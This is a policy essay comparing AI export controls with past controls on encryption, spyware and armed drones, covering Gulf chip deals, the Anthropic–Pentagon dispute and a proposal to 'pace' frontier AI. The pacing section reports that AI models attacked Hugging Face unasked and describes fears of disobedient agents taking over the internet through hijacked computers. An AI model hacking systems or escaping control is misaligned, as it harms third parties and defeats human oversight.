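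Published code soon undermined the limit. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with much longer keys. It spread abroad, and a federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann, but the authorities dropped the case without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect the decision had something to do with a book in which MIT Press had printed PGP's source code in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government never challenged the implied claim that the constitution protected the book as free speech.

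The mathematician Daniel Bernstein took that argument to court. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing rules restricted it unconstitutionally. The court set that ruling aside when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case added to the pressure but did not settle the law.

Industry probably mattered more. A typical American computer company made over half its sales abroad, and foreign competitors were willing to offer customers stronger security. In 1993 the government proposed an alternative, the Clipper Chip, which would have given telephones strong encryption while two federal agencies each kept part of a spare key. New America, a Washington think tank, reports that only two of 320 public comments supported it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to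 use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

By 1999 a bill to relax export controls on encryption had gone through five committees in Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. In January 2000 the government gave way and let companies export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it accused of supporting terrorism.

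Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls on encryption failed because software is so easy to copy. They are right if the aim was to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and criminals for good. But Diffie and Landau argue that the controls were remarkably effective at reducing the use of encryption, including inside the United States, where no law restricted it. Making two versions of a product was expensive, and selling a stronger one at home would have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior, so many companies sold everyone the weak version.

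This helped American intelligence agencies more than the key lengths suggest. Their equipment had only a fraction of a second to check whether an intercepted message was worth recording. Even 40-bit encryption would have seriously disrupted that sorting if a few percent of the world's messages had used it. The controls probably delayed routine encryption by some years, although encryption was also hard to build into products and few customers demanded it. Some of the damage remained in 2015, when researchers found that many browsers and websites still supported the weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s and that attackers could make them fall back on it.

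The controls on encryption worked against human rights. They left unprotected the people who used whatever software came with their computer. A government with its own cryptographers could do without American products, and a determined dissident could download PGP.

### Spyware

Spyware gets into a phone or computer and secretly copies messages, tracks the owner or switches on the microphone. Western governments began to control spyware exports after the Arab uprisings of 2011, when journalists and activists found references to European surveillance products in the files of fallen regimes. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, added tools for operating spyware and systems for monitoring internet traffic to its control lists. Each member, including Russia, decides which sales to license. Israel, the most important exporter, is not a member but controls exports under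 its own law.

Regulators struggled to define spyware without also covering the tools that protect people from it. When the US government published its draft rule in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need licences to report software flaws to colleagues abroad. The United States renegotiated with the other members, who agreed to exemptions in 2017, but the US rule did not take effect until 2022.

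A control list also doesn't stop a sale that the exporter's government approves. In 2015 Italy gave the Milan company Hacking Team a licence covering dozens of countries. Leaked company records then showed that its customers had included Sudan and Ethiopia. Italy withdrew the licence the following year.

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 made human rights an explicit test for exports of surveillance technology. A national authority can require a licence for surveillance technology that is not on a control list if it may contribute to internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a risk must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. This rule could apply to exports that the AI Act does not restrict, such as software for sorting faces by ethnic group. But it covers only products specially designed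 for covert surveillance, and a seller might argue that such software is an ordinary video tool. Because exporters must report the risks they find, the rule also gives them a reason not to check their customers too closely.

Two international agreements are voluntary. Under the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which the United States and three partners announced in 2021, about two dozen governments have promised to consider human rights when they license dual-use exports. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools, and more than 20 governments backed its code of practice in 2025. The code covers how governments control their own use of such tools as well as exports. Israel did not join either at the start.

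Despite the early controls, spyware spread widely. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, found that at least 74 governments had bought commercial spyware or digital forensics tools (which extract data from seized devices) since 2011. Forty-four were autocracies and 30 were democracies. Companies based in Israel or connected to it had supplied 56 of the 74. The count relies on public evidence, so it misses secret purchases, and it does not show how many more governments would have bought spyware without controls.

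The United States tried a more forceful method in November 2021, when it put NSO Group on the Entity List. NSO is the Israeli maker of Pegasus, which can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything. The Commerce Department said foreign governments had used NSO's products against journalists, activists and officials.

The listing hurt NSO. It already had about $500 million of debt, and the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that it might default. In 2022 an American defence contractor, L3Harris, dropped a plan to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected, and NSO cut about 100 jobs. Some of this might have happened without the listing, because an international press investigation had exposed the use of Pegasus a few months earlier. The Israeli government's response may have mattered more. Within weeks of the listing, it reportedly limited Israeli companies to selling hacking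 tools to 37 countries, down from 102. Since Israeli companies had supplied three-quarters of the known buyers, a decision by one government could affect most of the market.

Governments that lost one supplier could still look for another. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, identified 49 spyware vendors, along with hundreds of investors, suppliers and other companies and people connected to them. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that spyware from NSO's Israeli competitor Paragon had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. Paragon had promoted itself as a more responsible company that sold only to democracies.

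Americans also kept investing in the industry. The Atlantic Council found that in 2024 the United States became the largest source of investment in its sample of spyware companies. Putting a company on the Entity List does not stop Americans from investing in it. Blocking investment takes a separate Treasury ban, like the one on SenseTime.

In May 2025 an American jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million for hacking users' phones. In October the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. That month American investors bought control of the company. In January 2026 it published a transparency report that did not say how many customers it had refused or cut off. Pegasus remained in use. Breached.company's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* cites Amnesty International's finding that it was used against investigative journalists in Serbia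 in February 2025.

The listing therefore weakened one company, NSO, and probably reduced the number of governments Israel would let its industry serve. It worked less well than the listing of Sandvine. Sandvine could stop serving repressive governments and still have a business, but nearly all of NSO's customers were police forces and intelligence services.

### Armed drones

American controls on drones came from a rule about missiles, the Missile Technology Control Regime. When it began in 1987, most drones either flew one way as targets for missile tests or made short surveillance flights. Its founders therefore put large drones under the same strict limits as rockets. Later drones such as the American Predator and Reaper fly for many hours and return to base like aircraft, but the limits still applied to them.

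Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, counted only three countries with armed drones before 2011: the United States, Britain and Israel. Another 18 obtained them by 2019. In those years the United States sold armed drones only to France, while China sold them to 11 of the 18, according to the full article, reprinted in Majalla. Nine of those 11 were not democracies when they got their first armed drones.

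China never joined the missile regime and says that its export models fall just below the strictest limits. It also asked less of its customers than the United States did. From 2015, American policy required buyers to respect human rights law and barred them from using drones for unlawful force against their own people, and Washington could withhold spare parts if they did. A retired Chinese general said one of China's selling points is that it makes no demands about a customer's internal policies.

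In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), the political scientists then tested whether China's entry had changed which countries got armed drones, using yearly data on countries from 1994 to 2019. Before 2011, regime type made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and obtain armed drones. The researchers attribute this change to China's arrival as a seller. The timing matters because a permanent difference in demand between autocracies and democracies would have appeared in the earlier years too.

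But demand may also have changed after 2011. Iraq was fighting Islamic State, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates went to war in Yemen. According to the magazine article, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones, but with only 18 new owners, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The sales records are strong evidence of China's role.

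Some buyers got a worse product. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), which covers medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones such as the Reaper, collects reports of the problems. Iraq received at least four Chinese CH-4 drones in 2015, but a US military report suggested that only one still worked in 2019, after crashes and maintenance problems. Jordan reportedly disliked its CH-4s so much that it tried to sell them. American restraint may therefore have limited what these countries could do with drones for a few years, though it did not stop them from getting armed ones.

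Turkey then offered a cheap alternative that worked. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%. Turkey belongs to the missile regime, but the regime's strictest rule has a 500 kg payload threshold, which was chosen with nuclear warheads in mind. The rule did not cover Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, which carries only about 150 kg but could destroy tanks with small guided bombs.

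Drone Wars UK listed 54 countries with armed medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drones in November 2026, up from 48 in March 2025. Since the start of 2021, 24 countries had obtained their first such drones from Turkey. Human Rights Watch has documented many civilian deaths from Burkina Faso's strikes with Turkish drones. In Nigeria, which has bought both Chinese and Turkish models, a drone strike killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival in 2023.

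The United States responded by loosening its own rules. In 2020 it exempted some drones that fly slower than 800 km per hour from the strictest treatment. In September 2025 it decided to review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an official who said the policy would make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The policy could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

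Looser rules probably won't win back most of the market. American sales stayed rare after 2020, and CNAS attributes Turkey's success to quick delivery and its drones' performance in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. More American sales might not protect civilians either. A supplier can threaten to withhold parts, but the Saudi air force bombed Yemen while the United States was its main supplier. Limiting exports kept American drones out of some abusive campaigns but didn't prevent the campaigns, so it did much more to avoid complicity than to save lives.

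### How AI compares with the earlier technologies

| Technology | Scarce physical input | Number of suppliers | Ease of copying | Ease of detection | Agreement among suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few for sensitive plants | Hard, though less so for centrifuges | Reactors easy, secret centrifuge plants hard | Broad, with dangerous exceptions |
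| Ballistic missiles | Engines and special materials | Few, then more as Scuds spread | Slow | Flight tests easy, parts hard | Members only |
| Cold War computers | Advanced chips and machine tools | Few outside the West | Slow and costly | Hard after delivery | Strong, with disputes |
| Encryption | None | Many | Almost instant | Very hard | Weakened in the 1990s |
| Spyware | None | About 49 known vendors | Moderate, but needs new software flaws | Hard without examining victims' phones | Weak |
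| Armed drones | Little for simple models | Several countries | Moderate | Easy for large drones in use | Weak |
| AI chips | Advanced memory and chipmaking machines | One to three at many stages | Very slow | Moderate for shipments, hard for rental | Strong for now |
| Closed models | Chips to train and serve them | A handful | Partial by distillation, complete by theft | Developer can see requests | No common rule |
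| Open weights | Chips to run them | Several, led by Chinese companies | Almost instant | Very hard | None |

AI chips have more in common with nuclear material than with technologies that spread easily. Open weights have most in common with encryption, and closed models fall between the two. These comparisons are all imperfect, but they suggest that a government could succeed in restricting chips and still fail to restrict open weights.

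A temporary restriction on the best AI models could achieve more than the encryption controls did, provided that the models' developers don't publish them. A good encryption program stays useful for decades, so a country needs to obtain it only once, while a copied AI model is soon out of date. Encryption also runs on any computer, whereas using a large model on a whole population takes many chips.

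The legal comparison is weak too. Bernstein's case depended on programmers reading source code and using it to exchange ideas, but nobody reads a model's weights. A one-terabyte model, printed at 3,000 characters a page, would fill more than 300 million pages. American courts might still protect the publication of weights as speech, but they would need a different reason.

A licensing officer who sees an order for Pegasus spyware knows that the customer wants to spy on people, and only has to ask whom. An order for a general-purpose AI model is harder to judge, because the same model can write software for a hospital and profiles for the police. A human rights test therefore fits AI products made for surveillance much better than it fits a chatbot or a chip. However, a government that cut off a frontier developer would not face dozens of replacements the following year. A small team that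 finds a few flaws in phone software can start a spyware company, while a frontier developer needs billions of dollars and a huge number of chips.

Supporters of looser chip rules often argue that China will sell if the United States does not, as buyers who failed to get American drones did. This was largely true of drones, because China had a usable substitute and plenty to export, but it is mostly untrue of AI chips today, since Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and Chinese companies want nearly all of them. The argument is much stronger for surveillance systems and open-weight models, which China already supplies to the world. Allies can also weaken American controls, since Turkey did more than any other competitor to spread armed drones.

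## Do democracies hold partners and themselves to the same standard?

US chip controls do not follow human rights records. Freedom House gives Saudi Arabia and China the same score of 9, but the United States treats them differently. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have gained access to some of Nvidia's best chips since 2025, while Brazil, a democracy, faces a licence requirement that does not apply to the Emirati armed forces.

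### Chips for the Gulf

The United States used to block most large sales of AI chips to the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). So even the old restrictions had more to do with China than with how Gulf governments treated their residents.

President Trump changed the policy when he visited the region in May 2025. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a reported deal to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would get 20% of the chips, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest. For each data centre G42 built at home, it would have to build a matching one in the United States.

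The first approval for G42 was much smaller, but the US government has approved a good deal more since:

| Date | Approved buyers | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| November 2025 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies | No limit stated |
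| November 2026 | Qatar's state AI company and American-owned data centres in Qatar | 300,000 chips, at least 100,000 of them for the state company |

The largest known project is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI is building in Abu Dhabi with G42 and several other companies. Epoch AI expects the project to reach about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what it expects Huawei to produce in 2026, but none of the project's computing power was running in July 2026. In Saudi Arabia, Fortune (2025) reported, the state-backed company Humain announced a deal with Nvidia and Amazon to install 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh and another to build a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI. The Riyadh plan alone involves over four times as many chips as Humain's November approval covers, so these announcements are better evidence of what the companies plan than of what has been delivered.

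### What the United States asked for in return

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. Unnamed sources in NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* said that the wider agreements included terms to keep the technology from adversaries. G42 had already promised to give up its Huawei investments and equipment, and Humain had publicly promised not to buy from Huawei. The secret terms could also cover human rights, but no official has said that they do.

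The July 2026 rule on the UAE is public, so it is easier to judge. In the Federal Register, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites the country's help against Iran, its investments in the United States and its own export controls. When other companies ask for the same treatment, BIS will consider US national security and foreign policy interests, including how well the companies comply with export rules. The rule does not mention human rights.

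The rule also removes a point at which officials might have considered human rights. Since 2020, BIS has had a policy of weighing human rights when it reviews licence applications for most goods, but Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, can now buy advanced chips without applying for a licence. They can also use a licence exception for some goods that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, a category that includes police equipment.

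G42 and Core42 have the same access to chips only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must ask BIS to renew their approval. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) points out that the rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. If moving the headquarters were enough, G42 could pass a test based on its home country without dropping any customers.

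Under its November 2026 rule on rented chips, BIS requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts approved buyers in the UAE, as Holland & Knight notes, so an exporter needs a licence to sell these chips to Brazil's health ministry but not to the Emirati defence ministry.

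The risk of diversion is a good reason to require a licence, given how many chips have disappeared in Southeast Asia. But the UAE has its own ties to China. Egan notes that when G42 gave up its Chinese investments, they reportedly went to another fund controlled by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the UAE's national security adviser.

### The case for the sales

Supporters call the policy "Compute Diplomacy", a term used in the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). Egan argues that Gulf states have money, cheap energy and governments that can approve data centres quickly, so without safeguards they could eventually overtake the United States in computing power. For now they need American chips, and Egan wants Washington to use that leverage to tie them to American technology. If American companies supply the chips and run many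 of the data centres, Washington can set security rules and keep the most advanced training at home. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, adds that the UAE has become more important to American strategy toward Iran.

A common argument for selling advanced chips to Gulf governments is that they would otherwise buy from China. Egan, who supports the sales, does not think this likely in the near term, because China cannot make enough of these chips for its own developers, and concludes that the UAE would probably accept strict security conditions. By the same reasoning, the UAE might have accepted human rights conditions, such as keeping the chips away from agencies that police speech. The United States had the bargaining power to ask for such conditions and used that power to get Huawei out.

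American companies could in theory protect residents by refusing abusive customers, but they would have to know what those customers were doing. Egan recommends "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, so that the cloud company cannot read it. This would reassure Gulf governments that worry about American spying, and it could protect a foreign company's files from the Saudi authorities. But an American cloud company would find it harder to notice that a police force was using its chips to profile dissidents.

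### What rights groups fear

Human Rights Watch (2023) and other organisations asked Microsoft to suspend its plans for a data centre in Saudi Arabia, because the government might obtain data stored there and had a history of infiltrating technology companies to spy on activists. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, extends the concern to the UAE in *Cloud Expansion in the Gulf* (2025) and notes that both governments have used spyware against critics. GCHR warns in *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) about the language model that Humain is building, since such models influence people's access to information.

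Some of the surveillance is already in place or planned. ECDHR's *The Gulf’s Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance* describes a control centre at Neom, Saudi Arabia's planned city, that combines cameras, sensors and biometric gates to map people's behaviour and flag anything unusual. Human Rights Watch (2026) interviewed 38 migrant workers in Gulf states in March 2026 and concluded that the war in the region had brought a new level of surveillance of their communications. Workers had begun to censor their private messages. The war also made the UAE more valuable to Washington, which loosened its export controls a month after Human Rights Watch published its findings.

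None of these organisations has shown that American AI chips were used for the monitoring. Their argument is about what the governments could do with the chips, and it is strongest for chips that a Gulf state or its own companies control. An American company that trains a chatbot in Abu Dhabi for customers in Europe adds much less to the local police's power.

The UAE's conduct abroad is a more immediate problem. Just Security cites independent investigations indicating that the UAE supplied weapons to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary group. In January 2025 the State Department concluded that members of the RSF and allied militias had committed genocide. The UAE has repeatedly denied arming the group (The Jakarta Post, 2025). In August 2026 several US senators wrote to the State Department about the UAE's role, citing Human Rights Watch findings that the UAE had trained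 Colombian mercenaries who fought alongside the RSF (Sudan Tribune, 2026). A conduct test would at least require BIS to examine this evidence before letting the Emirati armed forces buy chips without a licence.

In Congress, opponents of the chip deals have often stressed other dangers. In May 2025, eight Democratic senators warned that the deals risked losing the American lead and letting adversaries get the technology (Export Compliance Daily, *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE Saudis*, 2025). In February 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and three colleagues proposed a resolution condemning the UAE sales after reports that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of Trump's cryptocurrency company four days before Trump took office (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). If the investment influenced the sales, neither human rights nor rivalry with China would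 fully explain them.

Companies apply the standard unevenly too. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the company's programme for building AI with foreign governments as "rooted in democratic values". The programme's first partner is the UAE, which Freedom House ranks among the world's worst countries for political rights and civil liberties, as Computer Weekly points out.

### What binds developers at home

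A democracy that demands respect for human rights from foreign developers should be able to say what it requires of its own. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, summarise its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so European law gives frontier developers at least one binding duty that concerns human rights.

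The effect of this duty will depend on enforcement, which began only in August 2026. The voluntary code that most leading developers signed lists four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. It gives them more discretion over how to identify other threats to fundamental rights. The Act also exempts purely military and national security AI, so it doesn't cover some of the gravest possible abuses.

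The United States has no comparable federal law. The nearest equivalent is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who disclose serious dangers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

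California's law does not address the use of AI to track protesters or profile a minority group, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Other American laws on privacy and discrimination still apply, but they were not written for frontier developers. When the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions, no AI law established which uses were prohibited.

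### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in its court filing that it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

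A respectable argument for the Pentagon's demand is that voters elect and can remove the government but not Anthropic, and that an army cannot easily rely on a tool whose maker may stop it from working. The argument is weak because it relies on the word "lawful". American agencies can already buy a great deal of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine it into profiles of millions of people before Congress or the courts decided whether that should be legal.

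On 27 February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in defence work.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results:

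| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Section 4713 of the procurement code |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Yes, and unconstitutional | Claim rejected |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

The two rulings conflict partly because the laws are worded differently. The California judge found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not make Anthropic an adversary intent on sabotage. The law the appeals court applied also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing national security work, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label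 Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The courts also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, which the difference in wording does not explain.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. It argues that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The objection is serious because almost every supplier decides what its product will not do. On 18 November the government asked the court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

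Anthropic's limits were also narrower than a human rights standard. It kept its ban on mass surveillance, but the ban protected Americans and not people in other countries. In May 2026, Amnesty International wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI about the human rights risks of military AI. Anthropic had not answered by the time Amnesty's *Global* (2026) appeared. OpenAI (2026) replied that AI can help democratic societies protect people and deter aggression, given appropriate safeguards and meaningful human oversight.

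### Does "responsible" just mean "allied"?

Chinese officials have long said that the United States uses principles as a cover for rivalry. When the United States issued its first major chip controls in October 2022, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused it of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. A year later, China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has criticised both powers. In Egan's account, he wants Brazil to develop its own AI instead of waiting for China, the United States or others to supply it.

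The Gulf deals support much of this criticism. Access depended on cutting ties with Huawei and helping American strategy, and no published condition concerned the treatment of residents. But alliances do not fully explain American decisions. The United States put the Israeli spyware maker NSO and Canada's Sandvine on its Entity List over human rights, although both come from allied countries. Money also sometimes outweighs both human rights and rivalry with China. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* notes that the United States has approved large sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, including some that the Pentagon links to China's military.

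Beijing and the rights groups also draw opposite conclusions from the same inconsistency. Beijing wants other countries to stop judging how it uses AI, but lax treatment of Abu Dhabi doesn't excuse the surveillance in Xinjiang. The rights groups want those countries to judge the UAE and the United States as well.

Defenders of democracies reply that democratic institutions matter even when governments behave badly. The Anthropic case supports them. The company publicly refused its own defence ministry, sued it, won in one court and kept criticising it after losing in another, while journalists reported on the dispute throughout. A Chinese developer could not count on any of this. But these institutions best protect people inside the country. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, and the Falun Gong members who sued Cisco over torture in China never got a trial. Courts and elections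 are therefore a better reason to trust a democracy's use of AI at home than its use abroad.

Another reply is that an uneven rule can still reduce harm. Keeping chips from one repressive government may protect its people even if another government gets them. This depends partly on where the chips go instead, because Nvidia can sell most of what it makes, and a chip the United States keeps out of China may end up in Saudi Arabia. Diverting it could still be worthwhile, since China has over a billion people to monitor, some of the world's best hackers and its own frontier developers. These reasons have nothing to do with alliances, and they support restricting China more tightly than the UAE, but they do not explain why the UAE should face no human rights conditions.

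Uneven standards have a drawback even where they reduce harm, because governments learn from them what to change. The Gulf states learned that dropping Huawei would get them chips, but nobody offered them more chips for releasing political prisoners. Uneven standards may also leave the United States with less help enforcing its rules. Brazil let Huawei into its 5G networks despite American pressure, and it has less reason to enforce American chip rules if they seem to serve only American interests.

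Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to countries with certified rules for frontier AI would be more even-handed. It would also deny large numbers of chips to domestic developers that refused oversight. The United States might not qualify today because it has no federal law of this kind. But the certificate would cover the safety and security of AI development, so a government could earn one and still use its models to find and jail critics.

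## Can a lead kept by controls be used to make AI safer?

Some supporters of export controls argue that keeping China behind would also make American AI safer. They reason that a developer with a comfortable lead can use part of it to test its models and fix their faults, while one whose rivals are close behind may feel it has to release its models early.

### The pacing argument

Amodei (2026) makes this argument most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants all frontier developers to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI's growing ability to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of equally disobedient but more capable agents could take over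 the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei calls the proposal "pacing", because developers would keep training models but improve them more slowly. Independent evaluators would work inside each company. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The argument for export controls then has three premises:

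1. Extra time would make AI safer. In 2023 models could barely act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study during a slowdown. Today's models can act, deceive and hack, and Amodei thinks another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.
2. Democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slow by more, Amodei argues, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. These would take the risks that American companies were avoiding and, if nothing went wrong, could dominate democracies militarily.
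3. Controls enlarge the lead. Amodei would deny China AI chips and chipmaking equipment, crack down on unauthorised distillation and improve security at AI companies.

If all three are true, tighter controls let democracies be more careful. Anthropic said in May that a close race also makes governments reluctant to regulate, and that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The second premise has drawn the most criticism. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei implies without evidence that people in China don't worry about losing control of AI. Official Chinese documents now warn of losing control, but the warnings have not yet slowed any Chinese developer.

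*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that AI could not fully take over improving itself, and would pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei would keep export controls and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also backs three export control bills. thezvi supports the bills but complains that Amodei never says whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it.

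Other developers quickly agreed with the September essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that none of them named a rate of progress they would accept, so agreeing required no sacrifice.

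President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). On 14 September he called it a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). His administration has since moved somewhat closer to the developers' position. By November the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry.

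Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global AI governance.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose that an American developer normally makes one month of progress each month. It slows to a speed of r, where 0.5 means half its usual speed, while its Chinese rival carries on as before. A lead of L months then lasts

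L ÷ (1 − r) months

During that time the American developer falls behind its own original schedule by (1 − r) × L ÷ (1 − r) = L months. So the delay equals the lead, whatever speed the developer chooses:

| Lead | Time until it is gone at half speed | At three-quarters speed | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 8 months |
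| 18 months | 36 months | 72 months | 18 months |

Most measurements in 2026 put the lead between four and eight months. That is too short for Amodei's extra year or two, which would require a lead about as large as the one Anthropic hopes tighter controls could secure. Taking the full delay would also use up the American developer's lead, leaving the two countries level and in the close race that Anthropic considers dangerous. A developer that wanted to keep four months in reserve could not delay at all with a four-month lead.

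### Would China slow down too?

These figures assume that Chinese developers would keep their speed when American ones slowed. They might slow too, because they learn so much from American models. If they slow to a fraction f of their normal speed, the lead lasts L ÷ (f − r) months. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese ones at three-quarters speed, an eight-month lead would last 32 months and allow a delay of 16 months. If both slowed equally, the lead would never run out.

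ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if it could not follow the United States. It calls following in this way "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese companies distill American models, and they can also copy methods that have already worked and buy training exercises for a fraction of what the first customers paid.

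Drafting makes it fairly safe for American companies to hold finished models back for longer. If they tested each model for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would also get it six months later, and the true gap might not change. But this would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the laboratory before any release.

Governments could slow the research itself by limiting the compute that companies spend on it. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, the American laboratories' sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so giving up half of their compute would cost the Americans roughly

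13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3 months

ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

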